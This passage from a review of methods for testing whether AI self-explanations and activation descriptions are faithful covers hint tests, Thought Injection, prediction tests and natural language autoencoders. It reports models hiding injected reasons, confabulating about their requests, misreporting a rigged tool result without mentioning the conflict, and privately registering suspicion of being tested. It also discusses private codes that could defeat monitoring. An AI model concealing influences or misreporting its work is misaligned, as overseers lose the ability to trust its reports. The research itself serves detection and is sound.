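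They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought failed the hint test. When they replaced each failed chain with an ellipsis, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one. They also gave each model the original question without the hint, followed by a chain of thought that the model had written after seeing the hint but that did not mention it. Chains written in response to the professor hint made the hinted answer more likely for every model and task.

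These experiments show that the chain of thought often affected the answer. But a chain of thought containing an argument for C can push the model towards C without showing the reader that the professor's opinion prompted the argument.

Zaman and Srivastava also introduced faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled explanations mentions the cue. They sampled 128 responses to each question. If n of these switched to the hinted answer, and m of those n mentioned the cue, then:

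faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − (n − m choose k) / (n choose k)]

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k explanations picked at random all omit the cue. If 40 responses switched to the hinted answer and two of them mentioned the professor, faithful@1 is 5%, faithful@16 is 65% and faithful@32 is 96%.

With the professor cue, faithful@16 reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the cue was hidden in metadata or in the formatting of example questions, the score hardly rose with more samples for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava reason that extra samples would not help if the model were unfaithful, so a rising score suggests that single explanations were merely incomplete.

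This inference is weak because the formula guarantees that faithful@k rises with k whenever some explanations mention the cue and others do not. In the example above, the curve would be the same if one of the model's twenty explanations were faithful and the other 19 were misleading. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if faithfulness were random, the curves for all cues would rise similarly. But a curve also stays flat when almost no explanation mentions the cue, so the curves may differ only because the model acknowledges some cues more often than others.

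Another problem is that the language model Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was often wrong. Judged against their own annotations, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. False detections matter more as k grows, because one among 16 explanations is enough to count as a success. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test on a stricter set of cases to allow for false detections, but they did not do the same for faithful@k.

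Even if we accept the measure, a reader usually sees only one explanation, and someone who did not know about the cue would have no reason to pick the one in sixteen that mentions it.

The distinction between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one also matters less when the omitted factor was decisive, as in a hint test, which keeps only cases where the hint changed the answer. A reader given other reasons would wrongly expect the model to answer C even without the professor's opinion.

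Zaman and Srivastava are right on the narrower point that an omitted cue does not make the rest of the explanation false, and that the hint test does not check the rest. They accept that the test is useful for measuring whether models report a known influence.

### Inserting a reason into the chain of thought

The incompleteness defence is harder to apply when the decisive reason is a single English sentence in the model's context. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, created this situation with a method they call Thought Injection. They wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

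Hao and colleagues then inserted a sentence that gave a reason to leave Einstein out into the model's chain of thought, and let the model continue. The plausible reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The extreme reason was that he was human and the model hated humans. Finally, they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. They counted an explanation as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

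| Model | Item still listed (plausible reason) | Item still listed (extreme reason) | Plausible reason disclosed | Extreme reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without the inserted sentence, every model listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the insertion changed the answers. When asked to explain their answers, the models often gave reasons unrelated to the inserted sentence, such as wanting a diverse range of fields.

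The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low, because Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 trials with an inserted reason, which would include those where Einstein was still on the list. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of the trials where Einstein was missing. With the same correction, every model's rate for the extreme reason would still be below 20%.

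Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason 71% of the time, so lack of access to the inserted text probably doesn't explain its low rate for the extreme reason. But developers train models not to produce hateful statements, and this may also make them less likely to repeat one as their own reason. That would produce the same misleading explanations even if the models had no aim of hiding the influence.

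A model can also misreport what someone asked it to do. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes asking six reasoning models for a haiku on one topic while injecting a different topic into their internal states. In all six, the injection changed what the model wrote when it had to quote the request.

### The prediction test

More capable models are less easily swayed by planted cues, so hint tests yield fewer usable cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give this as a reason to use a prediction test, also called a test of counterfactual simulatability. An observer sees the model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicts its answer to a similar case, such as an older patient. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it,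 and the tester compares both predictions with the model's actual answer.

Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as normalised simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations made the observer's predictions worse.

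Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five language models as observers. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually came from real data and differed in only one or two features. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The average NSG was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

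Some explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues report how often this happened for ten models, and the rates ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It answered that the car should continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it answered that the car should swerve.

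Explanations might also help observers for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. For example, an explanation that high blood sugar suggests diabetes would help an observer no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell only slightly, from 30.2–35.9% to 28.0–33.2%, depending on the family. They interpret this consistent difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanations came from a model with no access to the first one's computation.

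The size of the gain also depends on who is predicting the model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used yes-or-no questions that required some background knowledge. Explanations improved a weaker language model's predictions by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Human participants also predicted better with explanations. Chains of thought were no more useful than explanations written after the answer.

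Karvonen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with open-ended conversations. They looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had evidently misled the model, because the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

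Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the self-explanations of two Qwen models helped five observers, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effects of such edits. The explanations helped none of the observers. After the researchers trained the Qwen models on explanations from their own investigations, the new self-explanations helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because the specific predictions in them were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues' cases had a short list of features, most of them plausibly relevant, whereas almost anything in a long conversation could cause a strange response.

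Hint tests are artificial, but similar experiments have also found unfaithful chains of thought in ordinary use, without a planted cue. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. When they moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time.

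### Why the verdicts differ

A hint test resembles a prediction test with only one related input, the same question without the cue. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease from a patient's record that includes a consultant's note suggesting the diagnosis. In its explanation, the model cites the patient's age and chest pain. If those factors also affect the diagnosis, the explanation will help an observer predict the model's answers for younger patients or patients without pain. But if deleting the note changes the diagnosis, the explanation fails the hint test because it omits the note. Both results are correct, and a hospital whose records only sometimes include such notes would need to know both.

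An explanation passes a hint test only if it names the cue, but it can score well on a prediction test by including anything that helps the observer, such as general medical knowledge. A prediction test score is also an average, so a model can score well even if some of its explanations are seriously misleading.

| Test | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hint test | The model reports this kind of cue when it changes the answer | False reports, unless the test includes cases where the cue had no effect; false statements about anything else |
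| faithful@k | At least one of k explanations is likely to mention the cue | Whether the reader will see that explanation |
| Thought Injection | The model reports a reason that was in its chain of thought | Influences that never appeared in words |
| Prediction test | The explanation helps predict answers to the chosen related inputs | Causes that are the same in all those inputs |

All four tests compare an explanation with the model's behaviour or with text the model has processed, so an explanation can pass them and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an inaccurate description of how it added 36 and 59, but that description would help an observer predict its answers to many other sums.

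## Testing descriptions of a model's internal activity

Researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations and found that the model had inaccurately explained how it added 36 and 59. But an activation can contain thousands of numbers, so most readers can't use it until someone describes it in words. That description can be wrong about what information the activation contains or about what the model does with that information. Researchers have mostly tested for the first kind of error.

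### Labels for single neurons

A neuron is one number in an activation, and its value changes with the input text. To label a neuron, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of text, find the sentences on which the neuron's value is highest (its top-activating examples), and describe what those sentences have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows how this choice of examples can suggest a false concept. In one collection of text, the top examples for neuron 221 of BERT, an early language model, strongly suggested that it responded to song titles. The top examples had nothing to do with song titles when they came from another collection, 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey that covers this work, reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns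 per neuron across four datasets and describes BERT's activations as clustering by dataset. The top sentences from one dataset may therefore resemble each other partly because they share a source.

The 2021 paper recommended repeating such studies on several datasets. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had a language model write the labels and scored each one by how well it predicted the neuron's values on further text. A label can score well by naming something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to, and then fail on different text. The OpenAI researchers acknowledged this limit, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) also stress it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

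Other tests use the label to write new text and measure the response. Many of these tests now apply to fixed combinations of neurons, which researchers find by training a network to rebuild each activation from only a few such combinations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one that Neuronpedia, a public website, had labelled as web development instructions. It did not respond to text written from that label but responded strongly to text about the programming language Dart. Another combination had the automated label "third-person singular verbs" but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

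For a test of this kind, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) had a language model write 40 examples that fit the label and 40 that were completely unrelated to it. A label that is too narrow could easily pass. If a neuron responded to all computer code, the label "Dart code" would pass, because the neuron would respond strongly to the 40 Dart examples and weakly to 40 unrelated ones, such as recipes. "Song titles" might have passed for neuron 221 in the same way. The paper's second test is better suited to catching overly narrow labels, because a language model starts from a sentence that activates the neuron and picks which of five descriptions fits it.

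Labelling systems can also compare several candidate labels before choosing one. *SAGE* (2025) has GPT-5 propose four explanations from ten top-activating examples and then test them, so the initial candidates still depend on that selection of examples. Even a label that passes all these tests describes only what excites the neuron, not how the neuron affects the model's output.

### Natural language autoencoders

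A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at one position in one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It works as follows:

1. The verbaliser, a copy of the model, receives the activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
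2. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from, reads only those paragraphs and computes a new activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the new activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring them closer.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstructed one, the basic reward is minus the squared distance between them:

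Reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure overall quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. If guessing the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's was 0.15, FVE would be 0.7. The study's NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

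This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while FVE rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the source text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to the style of those summaries. The explanations therefore sound like reports of a model's thoughts partly because the verbaliser learned from another model's guesses about them.

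Many details in NLA descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA might name a king or a historical source that the passage never mentions.

### Testing one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check them against the source text. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the results were too noisy for the reconstructor to be more than a weak check on any single claim.

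Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims to false alternatives instead of deleting them. The explanations came from an NLA that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and they reconstructed activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. This is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depended on the general subject and very little on specific facts.

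Another way to judge a claim is to see whether it recurs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten positions of each text and found that claims about the final position were more likely to be true if they also appeared in explanations of earlier positions. They advise readers to trust broad themes and repeated claims over specific details that appear once.

Keeping only repeated claims is a form of selection that could remove the most informative ones. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations referred to deception only at the position of the misreported answer, not at the positions leading up to it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A strict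 filter for repeated claims would have deleted the references to deception that support this conclusion. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same verbaliser writes every explanation from similar activations and can repeat the same mistake.

### Better reconstruction, more unsupported claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of claims were false and that this share stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues reran the method on three open models and found that the share rose (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, we might instead expect training to reduce false claims.

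They had a language model split each explanation into claims and mark each one as supported by the source text, contradicted by it or unsupported. For each model, they combined the share of contradicted and unsupported claims with the number of writing defects into one index. As training went on, the index rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus). The explanations also became more useful, since a reader could answer more questions about the source text from them.

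A false statement might help reconstruction. In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained three wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Their endings resemble the real surname, which may have brought the reconstructed activation closer to the original.

The two studies used different models and different judges, so both results could be right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites another experiment, by Zhang and Turner, that supports the less favourable result. The share of claims that a language model judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. When Zhang and Turner started an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions, only 0.7% of its claims were plausible at the end of training, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary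 NLA.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which scores a single guess at the activation. Suppose an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability. A text that narrows this to east or west halves the possibilities, but the average of the two is still zero, so the best single guess does not improve and the text gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards text that helps a network recover the activation from a noisy copy, so text that rules out north and south is rewarded. Flow-NLA made unsupported claims less common, and the explanations remained about as useful on average.

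| Model | NLA released by Anthropic | Original method, rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The percentages are the share of claims that the source text contradicts or does not support. As Lek and colleagues make clear, they do not measure how often an explanation is wrong about the computation. If an explanation states that the model plans to end a line with "rabbit" and the word has not yet appeared, the source text cannot confirm the claim, even if it is true. An explanation could also correctly quote a phrase that had no influence on the output. High rates of unsupported claims are a good reason to distrust the details, but a low rate would not show that the explanation was faithful.

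### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the computation more directly by editing an explanation and using the edit to change the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They then subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one to get a difference, Δ, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

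h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The procedure worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

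The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have made that word more likely whatever the original activation represented. A second experiment avoided this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalised, changing only "reward" to "penalty". Steering with this edit at a single position made odd answers more common than steering with a random change did. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

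### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine an explanation which says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing that part with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

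They read the claim-deletion results in the same way. If reconstruction measured truth, all false claims should be equally useless. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as we would expect if reconstruction depended on how close a claim was to the right subject. The test also included only claims about the source text, not about what the model was doing with it.

In the steering experiments, editing an explanation changed what the model did, which seems to count against this argument. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor maps words such as "rabbit" and "rewarded" to a region of activation space, and that only the steering showed what that region does. A false description mapped to the same region would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

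The rabbit explanation supports their reply. It mentioned a "Foolish poetry!" header and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt. Steering still worked, probably because these errors appeared in both versions and largely cancelled out in the subtraction. A successful edit is therefore evidence about the words that changed, but the rest of the explanation could still be false.

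But the results show that NLA explanations can contain more than an identification. The statement that even numbers were rewarded implied a correct prediction about what would happen if someone reversed it, and Šekrst and Geld themselves propose giving explanations credit in proportion to such predictions. They are right that the successful prediction does not show whether the activation was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, because the edit would affect all three in the same way. They suggest editing the part of an explanation that describes a purpose and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it does not, readers should treat that part as unverified. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the description implies.

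Independent checks are easier to find for some behaviours than for others. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, NLA explanations mentioned the language well before the model used it. These explanations led researchers to training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. The researchers had no comparable training data to check when NLA explanations suggested that a model suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, explanations of more than 5% of the model's responses indicated this suspicion, and on seven of those 10 the model never expressed it in writing. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only encoded how artificial a prompt was would produce the same pattern.

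### Paraphrase tests

The verbaliser and reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code in which words do not have their ordinary meaning. Dingeto found such codes in all five runs of an experiment on small models with artificial data, where reconstruction depended on false wording. In some cases, a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording.

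Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Claude NLAs' explanations for codes by rewriting them. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor probably relied on ordinary meaning. Cutting the explanations to two or three sentences or removing contradictions lowered FVE considerably, but those edits also removed information.

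Denamganaï used paraphrase to test whether a reader could tell true statements from false ones. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as its topic, and then up to eight false versions, each with one or two facts changed. Other programs tried to pick the true account using only the NLA's explanation of an activation near the end of the conversation. Denamganaï measured each program's gain over its score with another conversation's explanation, and reported it as a share of the possible improvement. The NSG in the prediction tests is a similar measure with a different baseline.

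The score is the share of rival accounts ranked below the true one. A rise from 0.563 to 0.615 is a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%.

| How the program chose | True account as first written | True account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the account and the explanation using the NLA's reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Language model read the explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Language model read the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |

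These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor's gain almost vanished when the true account was reworded, so it had been matching wording rather than facts. The language model's gain persisted but was small, and for Gemma-3-12B it was about 25%. The explanations helped much more in identifying which conversation an account came from. Most of the programs that used Qwen's explanations or activations showed gains of 58% to 74% on this task. This fits Šekrst and Geld's view that reconstruction favours identification, although the facts in this test were about the conversation, not the model's reasoning.

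Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can rule out a private code. If a verbaliser swapped "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstructed activations would be identical, and so would the scores, but a person would read about the wrong animal. Unlike the score alone, a paraphrase test gives evidence against such codes.

Denamganaï also ran a hint test on Qwen2.5-7B. A simple classifier given the activation just before the answer could often detect whether the hint had changed that answer. Its AUC, the chance of ranking a random case where the hint changed the answer above one where it did not, was about 0.73, against 0.5 for guessing. It reached 0.84 on a set of questions where knowing the correct answer could not help. NLA explanations are meant to reveal what the model does not write, yet none of the 465 at that position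 mentioned a hint, and neither did any of the 630 for Gemma.

### Reducing false claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy directly. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 rounds, then for 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 also scored each explanation. Claude checked claims about the text against the text, and claims about what would come next against continuations that Qwen had written. The extra training substantially raised the share of checkable claims that were correct.

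Applying a similar reward throughout training had reduced false claims in the explanations, mainly by making them vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at a university, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". The short final phase mostly avoided this vagueness, and a judge's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

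Another drawback of the accuracy phase was that the NLA less often mentioned concepts that Bazzani and Mossing had artificially added to the model's activations. This is probably because the added concept was in the activation but not in the text, and the new reward had trained the verbaliser to keep to what the text supported. If so, the same training could make an NLA worse at reporting other things that a model represents but that don't appear in its input or output.

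The reward also did not directly improve claims about the model's reasoning, because Bazzani and Mossing instructed the judge to neither credit nor penalize claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state. An NLA trained this way could therefore describe the source text more accurately while its account of the model's computation remained as unreliable as before.

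## Choosing among several explanations of the same model

The tests described so far score one explanation at a time, but an analyst usually has several explanations of the same output to choose from, because changing the method or its settings, or running it again, can produce a new one. The explanation the analyst reports may be more faithful than a typical candidate, less faithful or about the same, depending on what the analyst looks for.

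### Where the alternatives come from

The choice of method alone can change an explanation completely. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compare algorithms that produce counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In their example of a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset, one algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account. Another instead raised the applicant's other investments from 0 to 24. A third changed all 14 features, including sex, and a fourth found no explanation.

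A single method can also give different explanations depending on its settings. LIME's result depends on how many variants of the input it generates and how quickly their weight falls with distance from the original. DiCE, a counterfactual algorithm, lets users list the features it may change, so if a lender leaves sex off the list, no explanation will include it.

Different reference data can also produce a different explanation, because SHAP values depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a further choice about whether the values that replace missing features must be consistent with the remaining features. The two options give the same SHAP values only if the features are independent. Suppose the lender's model ignores credit ratings, but ratings perfectly track missed payments. The rating gets a SHAP value of zero if the replacements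 need not be consistent, but the same value as missed payments if they must be.

Many methods also use random samples, so their explanations vary from run to run. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran several methods ten times on the same models and inputs. Their software library drew 25 samples by default for KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values, and 50 for LIME. By their criterion for stability, 25 samples were too few for KernelSHAP on each of the 270 models. For LIME, 50 samples were enough on 96 of 99 models that classified beans, but on only 1 of 20 that classified news articles.

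An analyst who picks among runs of the same method is choosing between results that differ only by random error. Switching from SHAP to one-at-a-time removal, however, changes what the explanation measures.

### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. To judge disagreement, they instead checked whether the methods gave different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19) or a different order among the top features (18).

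Krishna and colleagues used these answers to define six measures of agreement. The last column below shows their values for two explanations of the three-feature loan refusal. SHAP gave 22 points to the job change, 20 to missed payments and 15 to debt, while one-at-a-time removal gave 22, 25 and 20. The first four measures use only the top two features.

| Measure | What it measures | SHAP and removal |
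|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings of chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

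They then compared six methods on criminal justice, credit, news and image data. For a neural network that predicted criminal risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

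Krishna and colleagues tested only a few models on each dataset. Müller and colleagues later tested up to 100 and also concluded that practitioners cannot expect different methods to give consistent explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because each satisfies different mathematical requirements. It cites a proof that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

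In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, but chose gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date. Another third amounted to one explanation matching their intuition better, which means they were selecting by plausibility.

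Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two used a measure of faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, is based on these 14 people.

### What selection does to faithfulness

Suppose a selector scores n candidate explanations of one output and reports the one with the highest score. Let z be a candidate's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. Let F be its faithfulness, which has mean μ and standard deviation t across the candidates. If score and faithfulness are jointly normal with correlation r, then:

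F = μ + t × (r × z + e)

Here e is the part of faithfulness that is unrelated to the score, and it averages zero. The selector looks only at z, so e still averages zero for the winner. The winner's z averages m, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore:

Average change in faithfulness = r × t × m

The value of m is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. Choosing from 100 candidates therefore has only about 1.6 times the effect of choosing from ten. The sign of r determines whether selection helps or harms.

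The table shows three cases with ten candidates and t = 0.05, on a scale where perfect faithfulness is 1.

| What the selector scores | r | Average change in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, with a noisy test | 0.71 | +0.054 |
| Something unrelated to faithfulness | 0 | 0 |
| Reader preference | −0.2 | −0.015 |

In the first case, the test's random error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as that of faithfulness. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.071, so the winner's score is on average 0.071 × 1.54 = 0.109 above the mean, while its faithfulness is on average only 0.054 above the mean. The other half of the apparent gain comes from the test's random error and would disappear on average if the tester scored the winner again with fresh random samples.

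For any test of this kind, the real gain is r² times the apparent gain. Doubling the error would raise the apparent gain to 0.172 but lower the real gain to 0.034. Tests of self-explanations may be especially noisy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations, partly because a language model may answer differently when given a rewording of a prompt that people would consider equivalent.

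An explanation chosen by a score unrelated to faithfulness is, on average, as faithful as one picked at random, however high its score. The correlation of −0.2 between reader preference and faithfulness is an assumption. Such a correlation could arise if readers liked simple explanations and the model relied heavily on combinations of features.

The result also holds without normal distributions, as long as average faithfulness changes linearly with the score and m is recalculated for the actual distribution of scores. But the relationship may well not be linear at the highest scores, which are the ones that matter for selection. For example, the retraining test ROAR tends to give blurred saliency maps higher scores. It could be a fair guide to the faithfulness of sharp maps and still give the top score to a blurred copy if a developer included one among the candidates.

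Selection also can do little good or harm unless the candidates differ. Ten runs of a stable method are almost identical, so t is close to zero. Five runs each of two stable methods are effectively two candidates, which lowers m from 1.54 to about 0.56. If the candidates measure different things, as SHAP and one-at-a-time removal do, there may be no single faithfulness score to put into the formula.

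To predict how selecting for plausibility affects faithfulness, we need the correlation between the two among explanations of the same output, but studies often report a different one, such as the correlation across models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input so that their own answer would change. Larger models more often proposed edits that worked (a correlation of 0.87 with size), and their edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. A preference for human-like explanations might therefore favour the more faithful model, but this finding is of little help in choosing among several explanations from one model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between GPT-4o's ratings of plausibility and a causal measure of faithfulness, but this was also across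 models, and the sample was small.

Finally, the formula describes only average faithfulness. A selector that rejected every explanation mentioning gender might leave that average unchanged and still hide what a refused applicant most needed to know.

### Filters trained on human approval

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) used people's judgements to select explanations. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, and three crowdworkers judged whether each was acceptable. A smaller language model learned to predict these judgements and picked one of the five explanations. The table shows how often all three crowdworkers had accepted the chosen explanation.

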